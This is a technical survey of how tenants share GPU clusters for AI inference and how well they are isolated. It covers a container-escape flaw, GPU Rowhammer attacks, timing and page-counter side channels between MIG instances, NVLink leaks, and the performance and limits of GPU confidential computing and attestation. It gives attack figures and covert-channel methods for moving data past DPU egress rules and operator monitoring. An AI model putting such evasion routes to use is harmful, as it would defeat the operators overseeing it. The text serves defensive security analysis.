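Containers on one host share its kernel, including the GPU driver, which every program uses to control the GPU. Operators usually use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to give a container access to a GPU. The toolkit adds the necessary device files and driver libraries when the container starts, and needs administrator rights on the host to do this.

In July 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, disclosed a flaw in that step, CVE-2025-23266, which scores 9.0 out of 10 for severity. One of the toolkit's set-up programs inherited environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) from the container's image. Whoever builds the image chooses those settings, so a tenant could make the set-up program load the tenant's code and run it as the host's administrator. The tenant could then read or change the data and models of every other container on the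 machine.

Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. AI services that let customers supply their own images were most at risk. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters.

Dividing the GPU would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker did not have to get past the GPU. Running each tenant's containers inside that tenant's own virtual machine, as NVIDIA recommends, would have helped a great deal, because the flaw would then have given the attacker control only of a machine they already rented.

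### Taking turns on one GPU

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, explains that an NVIDIA GPU by default runs different users' programs in turn, giving each a short time slice. This wastes very little GPU time, because a busy tenant can use the time an idle one doesn't need. Each program has its own page tables, so it can't directly address another program's memory. But the programs still share caches and memory chips.

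Virtual machines don't remove this problem. Jin, Guo and Zhang built a side channel between virtual machines on a shared GPU, using the small caches that hold the GPU's recent address translations. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) exploits the time-slicing itself.

### Rowhammer

Sharing memory chips also lets a tenant corrupt data that it can't address. A memory chip stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, the neighbouring rows lose some charge, and a bit may flip before the chip refreshes them. This effect, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computers for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of it on an NVIDIA GPU.

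Their attack caused 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused 114,488 per gigabyte on the same model and 377,552 on an A5000. Memory chips defend against Rowhammer by tracking which rows are read unusually often and refreshing their neighbours. Attackers get around this defence by also reading decoy rows, and the earlier GPU attacks read the decoys as often as the rows that did the damage. Lin and colleagues found that the chips perform these extra refreshes only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. Concentrating on the damaging rows in between raised the reads per row to 6.6 times the earlier rate. They also had to spread the reads over different groups of threads, because the GPU merges repeated reads from a single group.

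*GPUHammer* lowered models' accuracy by flipping bits in their weights. In GPUBreach, a follow-up attack, changing a single instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library cut the accuracy of major image-recognition models from up to 80% to roughly zero, according to the University of Toronto. Checking the hashes of the model's weights would not reveal this change, because the weights stay the same. GPUBreach could also steal cryptographic keys from GPU memory. The accuracy figures are for image models, and language models may react differently.

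NVIDIA's main advice against the first attacks was to switch on error correction (ECC), which uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow a program by up to 10%. The affected cards appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets them repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three can pass as valid data or cause a wrong repair. That was enough when flips were rare, but at *GPUThor*'s flip rates, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes.

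Lin and colleagues tested this on an A6000 with ECC on. They caused a double flip about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. At the data-centre repair times measured in earlier research, this would put a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. They also gained administrator rights on the host by corrupting the GPU's page tables so that the GPU could write to the host's memory. This worked with a triple flip even when the host's IOMMU was on, but a double flip worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU shuts down within 10 milliseconds of detecting the error. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

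That experiment had no other tenants on the GPU, which made the layout of the GPU's memory predictable. An ordinary user took over the host, and an attacker who did the same on a host running containers would control all of them.

Most GPUs in large AI clusters use a different kind of memory, HBM. Lin and colleagues tested only one HBM card, the A30, and found no flips on it or on several newer GDDR6 cards. They did not report tests on an H100 or a B200. They point out that error correction built into memory chips has failed against multiple flips in ordinary computer memory, so The Hacker News (2025) was too confident in describing the H100 as unaffected because its chips have this kind of correction. So far, no one has demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the GPUs most common in large AI clusters, but there is also no good evidence that they are immune.

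A driver update can't fully fix the problem. OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites in the United States, summarises NVIDIA's guidance of August 2026. It recommends combining ECC with an active IOMMU, using data-centre cards where an attack would do more harm, and reviewing how users share GPUs. EGI SVG (2026), the vulnerability group of a similar European network, had advised sites in April to avoid sharing affected GPUs between tenants.

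### Dividing the chip with Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one data-centre GPU into as many as seven instances that run at the same time. According to Gu and colleagues, each instance gets its own compute units, part of the L2 cache, and memory controllers and channels. Rowhammer affects only rows close to each other in the same chip, so a tenant should be able to flip bits only in its own instance. An attacker might still use a flip in the instance's page tables to reach memory outside the instance, but none of the Rowhammer work above tested this.

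MIG does not divide everything, however.

| Part of the system | Does each MIG instance have its own? |
|---|---|
| Compute units, L2 cache, memory controllers and channels | Yes |
| Cache for address translations | Not on the Ampere generation; NVIDIA says it closed this leak on Hopper |
| Effects of memory barriers | No, they cross between instances |
| Counters for moving memory pages | No, on the GH200 |
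| PCIe connection to the host | No |
| GPU driver | Not if the tenants use containers on one host |

*Behind Bars* (Gu et al., USENIX Security 2026) reports that memory barriers from one instance on an H100 slightly delayed memory reads in the others. A barrier is an instruction that makes the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. The driver issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, a small piece of work that the host hands to the GPU. A certain kind of read normally took around 1,570 clock cycles, and a neighbour that kept launching kernels slowed it by about 11 cycles (0.7%). The attacker needs only an ordinary account in a neighbouring instance and access to the GPU's clock.

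Those 11 cycles were enough to recognise which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with a score of about 94% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. The attack could also count the tokens in an answer. Decode launches kernels much more densely than prefill, so the attacker can measure how long decode lasts. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the count was exactly right 97.4% of the time.

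Counting tokens works only if the victim answers one request at a time. A busy server processes many requests together, so the attacker can't tell which length belongs to which prompt. Gu and colleagues reply that operators mostly use MIG for lightly loaded models, which often handle one request at a time. This seems fair, and it means the small customers most likely to rent an instance are the most exposed.

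The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but kernel launches didn't produce them, so the attack on language models failed. In this respect the newer generation isolates tenants less well, although NVIDIA designed that generation's MIG to support confidential computing and documented it as preventing cache attacks. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for it. Changing between driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025 made no difference. They reported the leak to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged it, asked for a three-month delay and allowed publication from 13 October.

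### A leak through page counters

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) attacks the GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU so that the GPU can work directly on the host's memory. Counters on the GPU record how often a GPU program uses a page of host memory. After 256 accesses, the GPU interrupts the driver, which moves the page into the GPU's own memory.

The attacker and the victim had separate MIG instances and separate containers. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 counters that control when pages move, in eight groups of 32, and that all instances share them. A program can use up a whole group, which resets a neighbour's counter and keeps the neighbour's page from moving. The neighbour can detect this by timing its own accesses. A second leak comes from the shared driver, which takes longer to move the attacker's page when it is also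 handling another tenant's requests.

| What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|
| Sent data between instances through one group of counters | 8,500 bits per second, 1.5% errors |
| The same with two groups | 15,500 bits per second, about 5% errors |
| Sent data through delays in the driver | 8,100 bits per second, 4% errors, but only about half of all runs worked |
| Identified one of 20 language models | About 94% accuracy |
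| Trained on a research testbed's machine, attacked a cloud company's | 72% accuracy |
| Estimated the number of tokens in a prompt and its answer | Off by 4.6 tokens on average |
| Identified one of 25 programs running only on the processor | About 89% accuracy |

The 72% is the most informative identification result, because an attacker will rarely have the victim's exact set-up for training, and guessing among 20 models would succeed 5% of the time. The attack on processor programs works even if the victim doesn't use the GPU at all. The token estimate is weaker evidence, because it comes from 20 short prompts to a model with a billion parameters, and the attacker recognised the end of each answer by the program shutting down. A real inference server loads its model once and keeps running, so it would presumably reveal less.

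NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues correctly reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA's point about coarseness has some merit, because neither *PAGE404* nor *Behind Bars* recovered any prompt text.

The coarseness matters much less when both sides cooperate. Suppose an attacker has broken into a worker whose DPU blocks all unapproved outgoing traffic, and has also rented the neighbouring instance. The worker can pass data to the neighbour inside the GPU, where the DPU's rules don't apply. At 8,500 bits per second, sending a 1,000-token prompt would take about four seconds, while sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about two years. These channels are therefore a realistic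 way to steal keys and conversations, but not large models.

Separate counters for each instance would close the first leak. Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver might reduce the second, but NVIDIA doesn't support this on Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. It may not be enough anyway, because Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite MIGraine, another 2026 attack, which found leaks between MIG instances even when each belonged to a different virtual machine. *Veiled Pathways*, from 2024, had already found other leaks, including one through changes in the memory's clock frequency. Researchers keep finding shared parts that MIG doesn't divide, so operators should expect more leaks.

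### Whole GPUs and the links between them

If each tenant has a whole GPU, these attacks inside the chip no longer work because there is no other tenant on it to attack. Smaller jobs waste more of the GPU, though, and a model that would fit into one of seven MIG instances leaves most of it unused.

Tenants with separate GPUs may still share NVLink, as in Jain and colleagues' threat model. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that if one tenant's GPU can address memory on another's, the first tenant can spy on the second GPU's cache. Blocking that access doesn't necessarily hide NVLink traffic. *NVBleed* (2025) found that ordinary users could read NVLink performance counters, which revealed what other applications were sending. The timing of transfers also leaked information. The attacks worked on a local server with P100 GPUs and on a Google cloud machine with eight V100s.

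Both of those GPUs are several generations old. Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who all also worked on *NVBleed*, say that attacks that rely on filling a link have become harder as links have become faster. Faster links do not protect against attacks that read a counter, so operators should keep tenants from accessing it.

On Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for confidential computing assigns all the GPUs on a server's shared NVLink network to one tenant instead of separating tenants within the network. A tenant who needs only two of eight GPUs must therefore take all eight.

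### Dividing the links with NVSwitch partitions

The newer B300 servers can divide the NVLink network itself. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes an eight-GPU server in which all the GPUs connect through two NVSwitches. Before a tenant's virtual machine starts, the operator's Fabric Manager software configures the switches so that traffic can flow only between the GPUs in that tenant's partition. This takes 10 to 20 seconds.

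The operator has to choose from a set list of GPU partitions. Fabric Manager offered fifteen: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. A job that needs three GPUs has to take four, and one that needs five has to take eight. The pairs also appear to be fixed, so two free GPUs from different pairs would be no use to a tenant who needs two linked ones. A scheduler therefore has to place small tenants carefully.

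Yin and Wang, of the confidential computing company Phala, ran confidential VMs on these partitions. In a VM with two GPUs, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the 33-gigabyte KV cache from the earlier example would take about 65 milliseconds to transfer. With NVLink off, GPU communication fell back to a path that carried only 10 megabytes per second, and the same transfer would take almost an hour. An operator therefore can't simply switch NVLink off to protect tenants.

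They then ran two such tenants at once on different partitions, both with confidential computing on. Each detected only its own two GPUs and none of the network cards that manage the switches.

These results show that the mode works, but not yet that it withstands an attack. Yin and Wang checked which GPUs each tenant could find, but reported no attempt to send traffic into the other partition or to learn about the other tenant from delays in the shared switches. Two tenants with four GPUs each also started successfully, but ran no GPU programs. A fault in Fabric Manager prevented computing tests with all eight GPUs. Yin and Wang also made no comparison with confidential computing off, so the effect of encryption on NVLink's speed is unknown. Most of the paper's figures come from single runs, and the server had 8 GPUs, while NVIDIA's large racks have 72. Tenants also have to trust Fabric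 Manager, which they can't yet verify.

### Which arrangement resists what

The table assumes that the operator has installed current software and that the isolation between virtual machines works. "Timing leaks" refers to leaks inside the GPU or on NVLink. The idle shares are for a server with eight GPUs.

| Sharing mode | Container escape | Rowhammer by another tenant | Timing leaks | Cost in utilisation |
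|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers taking turns on a GPU | Exposed to the next flaw like CVE-2025-23266 | Exposed on some GDDR6 cards | Exposed | Lowest, because tenants use each other's idle time |
| Virtual machines taking turns on a GPU | Resists | Exposed on some GDDR6 cards | Exposed | Low |
| MIG instances in containers | Exposed | Probably resists, untested | Exposed | Moderate, because nobody else can use the idle part of an instance |
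| MIG instances in virtual machines | Resists | Probably resists, untested | Exposed | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Whole GPU in a virtual machine, no NVLink | Resists | Resists | Resists | High for small models, and unsuitable for models that need several linked GPUs |
| NVSwitch partition in a virtual machine | Resists | Resists | Resists inside the GPU, untested between partitions | A job for three GPUs leaves one idle, and a job for five leaves three idle |
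| Whole server for one tenant | Resists | Resists | Resists | Highest, since a job for two GPUs leaves six idle |

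## Can prompts and model weights be kept from the cluster's operator?

A tenant who rents a whole server doesn't share it with other tenants, but the operator can still access it. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can read a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor and the GPU's memory through PCIe. NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation to close both routes. It requires a processor that can run confidential VMs, which in practice means one with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

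NVIDIA has published few details of the design. Much of what outsiders know comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who studied the H100 in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and a later version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026).

### Extending a confidential VM to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine (VM) blocks the hypervisor from reading its private memory. It also blocks network cards, drives and GPUs, because the operator controls these devices and could use one to copy the data. The GPU therefore can't fetch data directly from the VM's private memory, as it could from an ordinary VM's memory.

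The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode, and the change takes effect at the next reset. As the GPU restarts, a small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU. The second processor then checks and starts a third, called SEC2, which handles security tasks such as erasing memory. These checks should stop an operator from loading altered firmware, but an old version with a known flaw would pass, because NVIDIA signed it too. The operator can also switch confidential mode off. The tenant therefore needs an attestation from the GPU that lists its identity, firmware and current settings.

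In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers (the addresses through which software reads and changes its settings). It also blocks the host from a protected region that can cover about 90% of GPU memory. Data in that region is in plaintext. NVIDIA relies on blocking access rather than encrypting the data because the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes as impractical.

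*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as encrypted in GPU memory. This appears to be a mistake, since Gu et al. and Yin and Wang both describe a firewall without encryption. If the memory were encrypted, deleting the key would be enough to protect the data from the GPU's next tenant, but with plaintext the GPU also has to wipe the memory before that tenant can use it.

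NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the two use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, with separate keys for each direction of traffic and each part of the GPU.

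The VM and the GPU exchange data through staging buffers in ordinary host memory, which the operator can also read. The sender therefore encrypts the data with AES-GCM before putting it there, and the receiver checks it for changes and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Each side also counts the messages and uses the count in the encryption, so an earlier message that is recorded and sent again fails the check.

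### A model key, a prompt and an answer

A company that runs its model on somebody else's cluster can store the weights there encrypted and keep the key elsewhere. NVIDIA describes how the key reaches the GPU server in its design for confidential containers, which run each group of containers inside a small confidential VM.

The VM starts without a key. A program inside it contacts a key broker outside the cluster and sends signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The broker passes them to an attestation service, which compares them with a list of approved hardware, firmware and software, and can ask NVIDIA or Intel to check the parts they made. If everything matches, the broker issues a token, which the VM uses to request the key. The broker then sends the key into the VM's encrypted memory.

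The VM can now decrypt the weights, but only in its private memory. To load them into the GPU, it encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer. The GPU copies them into its protected region and decrypts them there. The weights are encrypted on disk, in the staging buffer and on the PCIe connection, where the operator handles them.

This protects the model only if the operator doesn't control the broker. An operator who could edit the broker's list of approved software could add a program that copies the weights out, and a VM running that program would pass the check without any forgery. The model's owner should therefore run the broker or choose an independent party to run it.

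The VM must also pass the check before it can use the GPU. The driver's "ready state" records whether the system has met the attestation requirements. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, resetting this state afterwards stops the driver from loading until the VM restarts.

A user's prompt needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM. If the connection ends at the operator's gateway, as in the pipeline described earlier, the operator can read the prompt there even if the GPU is protected. NVIDIA leaves this connection to the application. Inside the VM, the serving program splits the prompt into tokens and sends them to the GPU through a staging buffer. The GPU computes the KV cache and the answer in its protected region. It encrypts each new token before returning it to the VM, which decrypts it and sends it to the user over the encrypted connection.

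The operator can still see when a request arrives, how much data goes in and out, and how long the answer takes. The serving program inside the VM reads everything in plaintext, so the user has to trust whoever wrote it. A flaw in vLLM or a timing attack by another customer on a shared prompt cache is as dangerous there as on an ordinary server.

### What outsiders could find out about the H100

The only open-source component the IBM and Ohio State researchers had was NVIDIA's kernel driver, which they modified to record its messages to the GPU. They also replaced the encryption library that NVIDIA's closed software uses with a version that logged every call, revealing which keys the software used. They filled some of the gaps from NVIDIA's patents and marked the rest as speculation.

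To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million control register addresses from the host, on one H100 in normal mode and one in confidential mode. The number of addresses with a readable value fell from roughly 333,000 in normal mode to 1,042 in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't documented what those 1,042 contain. The paper says confidential mode hides 99.78% of the control registers, because that share of the addresses returned zero. This overstates what the test shows about the firewall, since over 80% of the addresses returned errors even in normal mode.

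The researchers then traced six kinds of data that cross the connection between the VM and the GPU.

| Data path | What is protected | What the operator can still learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's managing processor | The commands and replies | Which messages are waiting, and often their type; their order |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its duration |
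| Reports of memory errors | The reports | That an error has occurred |
| Moving memory pages between host and GPU | The page data and most commands | The queue used to set up the other channels |
| Orders to erase memory | Signed against changes, but not encrypted | The orders themselves, and the signal that erasing has finished |
| Programs, prompts and weights (CUDA) | Probably everything sensitive | Unknown, because the software is closed |

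The weakness in the first row is easy to exploit once an attacker knows about it. The driver keeps a plaintext table of memory addresses so that the GPU can find its messages, and the first entry is the table's own address. The operator can find the table by checking the start of each page of the VM's memory for that page's own address, then follow the table to every message queue. The messages are encrypted, but the pointers that mark the next message are not. The operator could change a pointer to make the GPU skip a command, repeat one or run commands in a different order.

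Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity. They recovered no prompts or weights, and the contents were well protected on most of the paths. They suggest simple remedies, such as encrypting the pointers along with the messages. They also worry that the signal reporting erased memory is unprotected. An attacker on the host could change it, and the driver might then proceed as if the GPU had finished erasing data when it had not.

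The last row shows the study's biggest gap. Prompts and weights travel on the only path whose software nobody outside NVIDIA can read, so the researchers could observe its keys but had to guess how it protects some of the data. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but neither version of the paper records a reply or a fix.

### What it costs on Blackwell

Yin and Wang measured the overhead on a B300, the most powerful GPU in their study. Like their NVLink results, these figures come mostly from single runs by a company that sells confidential computing, so small differences mean little.

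| Test on a B300 | Normal | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,574 trillion operations per second | 1,570 | −0.2% |
| Copying data to the GPU | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s | −80% |
| Serving a 120-billion-parameter model at a low, fixed request rate | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1% |
| Serving a 27-billion-parameter model under load | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
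| Serving a mixture-of-experts model under load | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
| First token after restoring a cache from host memory | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Computation runs at 99.8% of its normal speed because the GPU works on plaintext in its own memory. Nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data between the VM and the GPU. At the measured speeds, the 3.3-gigabyte KV cache from the earlier example takes about 0.06 seconds to copy into a normal GPU and 0.29 seconds into a confidential one. For the 33-gigabyte cache, the times are 0.6 and 2.9 seconds.

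Encryption is only part of the reason. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting a large transfer took about 0.1 seconds per gigabyte, about thirty times faster than the software AES in the earlier test by Luo and colleagues. But the work for each GPU ran on one processor core at a time, and adding threads to the program did not speed up copying. Yin and Wang got around this limit by having several processes, each with its own session on the GPU, copy data at once. This raised the total to 34 gigabytes per second, a rate at which the 3.3-gigabyte cache would take about 0.1 seconds to copy.

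The bigger slowdowns in serving come from losing the overlap between copying data and preparing the next step. Normally, the GPU sends back the latest tokens while the CPU does that preparation. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for each copy to finish, even if it requested an asynchronous copy, and the copies run one at a time. vLLM still does the extra work needed for overlap, so its usual setting becomes slower than turning overlap off.

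On the 27-billion-parameter model, turning off the overlap raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode. This single setting closes 57% of the gap and leaves a loss of about 9%. It also cut the wait after a cache restore from 935 to 413 milliseconds, almost the normal time. Yin and Wang had first suspected the small copies themselves. In one profile, 1,138 of them accounted for almost the whole slowdown, averaging 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. But patches that combined some of the copies or reused their memory barely helped.

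A second fix keeps the overlap but has a separate thread wait for the copies. With 512 requests at once, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 normally, which closes about half the gap. Yin and Wang claim that it closes up to 92% of the gap, but their numbers don't support this, because 92% is the patched server's speed as a share of normal speed. Yin and Wang lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test.

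Their claim that model loading is 34 times slower under confidential computing is also misleading. With confidential mode on in both tests, a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with vLLM's standard method and 8.4 seconds with a loader that used several GPU sessions. The 34-fold difference therefore comes from the loader, and the paper gives no loading time for normal mode.

### Can the cost really be as low as 1%?

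Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, report that confidential computing slows a well-configured server by 1 to 3%. They compared the same B200 machine with confidential computing on and off, and repeated their most important test five times in each mode. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

The same study found losses of 34 to 39% with the standard version of SGLang on a single GPU. The cause was again the lost overlap, which a separate thread for copying remedied. With this and other patches, another model on one GPU usually ran within about 1% of its normal speed, although one combination of long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5%. Two companies found the same problem and much the same fix on different Blackwell GPUs, which makes the explanation fairly convincing. Asad and Grunseid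 say that serving frameworks don't yet include the fix as standard, so a team that only switches on confidential mode may well lose a third of its throughput.

They also measured how long the host takes to submit work to the GPU. Each submission normally takes about 3.5 microseconds, but takes 15.7 in confidential mode because the command channel is encrypted. A step that required 181 submissions took 2.4 times as long as in normal mode. When they recorded the whole step in advance as a CUDA graph, which the host can start with one command, it took only 4% longer than in normal mode. Real serving engines often split each step into many smaller graphs, so they can't avoid the delay completely.

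The loss also depends on the length of the answers. It is 1 to 3% for prompts of about 1,000 tokens with answers of about 2,000, but it rose to 14% when Asad and Grunseid shortened the answers to 256 tokens on eight GPUs. The GPUs have to combine their results during prefill, and encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay. A long answer spreads that delay over many tokens, while a service that only sorts documents into categories would incur it again for every short reply. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13% for a similar reason.

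These tests also show how much encryption slows NVLink, which the B300 results did not. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18% and raised the time for a very small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For adding up results across all the GPUs, the paper reports a 10% drop in speed, but the speeds it lists are 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16%.

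A hospital or law firm that couldn't otherwise use a shared cluster may accept even the higher losses. An operator with thousands of GPUs will find them harder to accept, because a 28% loss means buying almost 40% more GPUs to serve the same users.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Confidential computing works poorly with the pipeline in which one server writes directly to another's GPU memory. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU blocks direct RDMA when confidential mode is on. The KV cache then has to go from the first GPU into its VM, across the network to the second VM, and into the second GPU.

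They didn't measure this route, but its delay can be estimated from the B300's copying speeds. Moving a 3.3-gigabyte cache out of one GPU would take about 0.27 seconds, and moving it into the other about 0.29. Done one after the other, the two copies would take about 0.56 seconds, not counting the network, compared with 0.066 seconds for a direct transfer over a 400-gigabit card. A server could hide some of the delay by sending one layer while it computes the next.

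The detour through the VM's processor does allow ordinary software such as TLS to encrypt the cache for the network, which is impossible with direct RDMA. A single core on the B200 machine could encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second, so processing 3.3 gigabytes would occupy one core for roughly a quarter of a second on each side.

An operator may do better to keep prefill and decode on the same server, but this works only if the server has enough GPUs for both phases. Two linked B300s reached 510 gigabytes per second inside a confidential VM, and at that rate transferring the same cache would take under 7 milliseconds.

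Newer hardware should remove the detour through staging buffers. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential VM check a device and then give it direct access to private memory, while the PCIe connection encrypts the traffic in hardware. Both the processor and the device must support TDISP. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux added its first support for encrypted PCIe connections in February 2026.

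Direct RDMA would be faster, but the VM would have to trust the network card, which the operator manages, as well as the GPU. With Intel's version of the technology, any device that can read the VM's private memory becomes part of the trusted computing base. A flaw such as CVE-2025-23350, which let a tenant run code on BlueField and ConnectX cards, could then expose data that the staging buffers now keep from the card.

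NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin rack would extend confidential computing across all 72 GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. This could let prefill and decode share a much larger protected area. The Blackwell measurements are a poor guide to the performance overhead of doing this, because neither study used more than eight GPUs.

### Private inference services already in use

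Apple, Meta and Google have built services that are supposed to hide users' requests from the company that runs them. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too large for a phone or laptop. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. In all three, the user's device first checks a machine's attestation, then encrypts the request so that only a machine that passed the check can read it. A relay hides the user's network address, which makes it harder for an insider to direct one person's requests to a compromised machine.

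They differ most in whom the user has to trust. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts Apple has no second company to rely on. To address this, Apple publishes the software images, which researchers can run on their own computers. Its devices send data only to servers whose software is in a public log. Apple has also offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and Apple says they delete a request's data after answering it.

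Google uses its own AI chips with confidential VMs on AMD processors. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system before Google announced it. It found that, under certain conditions, timing differences in the relay could reveal who had sent a request. Google considered this a low risk because so many people use the service at once. NCC Group also found flaws in the attestation software, some of which could have taken the service down. It concluded that Google had limited what insiders could do, unless Google as an organisation decided to look at the data, which is much of what a sceptical user would worry about.

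Meta's system is the closest to the one in this section, because it combines AMD's confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Its users have to trust both chip makers as well as Meta's code, but an attacker inside Meta can't alter AMD's or NVIDIA's hardware. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy guarantee. Meta then patched them. In one, the VM loaded some settings after the processor had measured its software. An insider could have used those settings to add malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

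These flaws were in relays, settings and attestation code, which every company has to build for itself around the hardware. None of them required an attacker to break the encryption. An operator that buys confidential GPUs gets the same hardware protection as Meta, but it needs to have its own surrounding software reviewed just as carefully.

### What the operator can no longer monitor

Hiding a tenant's VM from the operator also hides whatever an intruder or a dishonest tenant does inside it. The clearest example is the effect on Argus, NVIDIA's DPU service that looks for intruders by reading the host's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that devices cannot directly access a confidential VM's memory by default, and a DPU is one of those devices. It could still read the staging buffers, but they contain little except ciphertext. NVIDIA also lists memory inspection among the host actions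 that can't expose the contents of a confidential container. An operator therefore can't make full use of both Argus and NVIDIA's confidential computing on the same workload.

DOCA Vault can still deny a file to the whole machine, but it can no longer identify which program inside the VM requested it, because that information came from Argus. If the tenant encrypts the drive, the DPU can't read file names or contents either.

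In confidential mode, the GPU also disables its performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the server's management controller can read only general health data from the card. These restrictions should prevent leaks through NVLink counters, like the one in *NVBleed*, but they leave the operator with fewer ways to find out why a GPU is slow or whether a customer is misusing it.

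Network rules work almost unchanged for confidential VMs. A VM's packets still need a readable destination address and must pass through the DPU or a network card that the DPU controls. The operator can therefore restrict a decode worker's outgoing connections as before, even if an attacker has taken over the VM. The DPU can also count packets, measure their size and cut off a machine that sends far more than it should.

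The operator can't inspect the contents of traffic that the tenant encrypts, so a stolen document sent to an approved address will look like any other transfer of the same size. This was already true of ordinary TLS, but on a normal server the operator could still look for the theft in memory, which a confidential VM prevents.

The tenant can instead run a monitoring program inside the VM. The operator could make this a condition of service and use attestation to check that the VM started with an agreed version of the program. But a program that reads all of the VM's memory and reports to the operator would undo the confidentiality, so the tenant would need to examine its code and strictly limit what it sends. An intruder who controls the VM's kernel could also switch the program off or feed it false information, and the attestation at start-up wouldn't reveal that.

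For most inference servers, strict network rules and a monitor that the tenant controls seem a reasonable substitute for memory inspection. These measures are less adequate for AI agents that browse the web and run code, because the operator can't restrict the agents to a short list of addresses, and the tenant may be the only party able to notice a problem.

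## How can an outsider check that the boundary is in place?

An operator can switch off a GPU's confidential mode and tell the tenant that it is on. The tenant's programs would still run, probably a little faster, and most tenants can't visit the data centre to check. Evidence that the mode is on therefore has to come from the hardware, through remote attestation.

### From a key in the chip to a decision

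Suppose a hospital wants to send the key that decrypts its patient records to a confidential VM on an AMD processor. AMD puts a secret into every processor during manufacture. The processor derives a signing key from this secret, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate lets the hospital tell a genuine AMD chip from a program that imitates one.

Before the VM starts, a small security processor on the chip computes a hash, called the launch digest, of the VM's initial contents. Engineers call this step measurement. If the operator changed even a single byte of those contents, the hash would be different.

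The hospital then sends the VM a nonce, here a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the VM requests a report over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read or change, and it can add 64 bytes of its own. It needs them for more than the nonce. A report with only the nonce would prove that a genuine VM exists somewhere, but not that the hospital's connection ends inside it. The VM can solve this by hashing the nonce together with the public key that it uses for the connection:

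$$\text{report data} = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{public key})$$

With SHA-512 as the hash function $H$, the result is exactly 64 bytes long.

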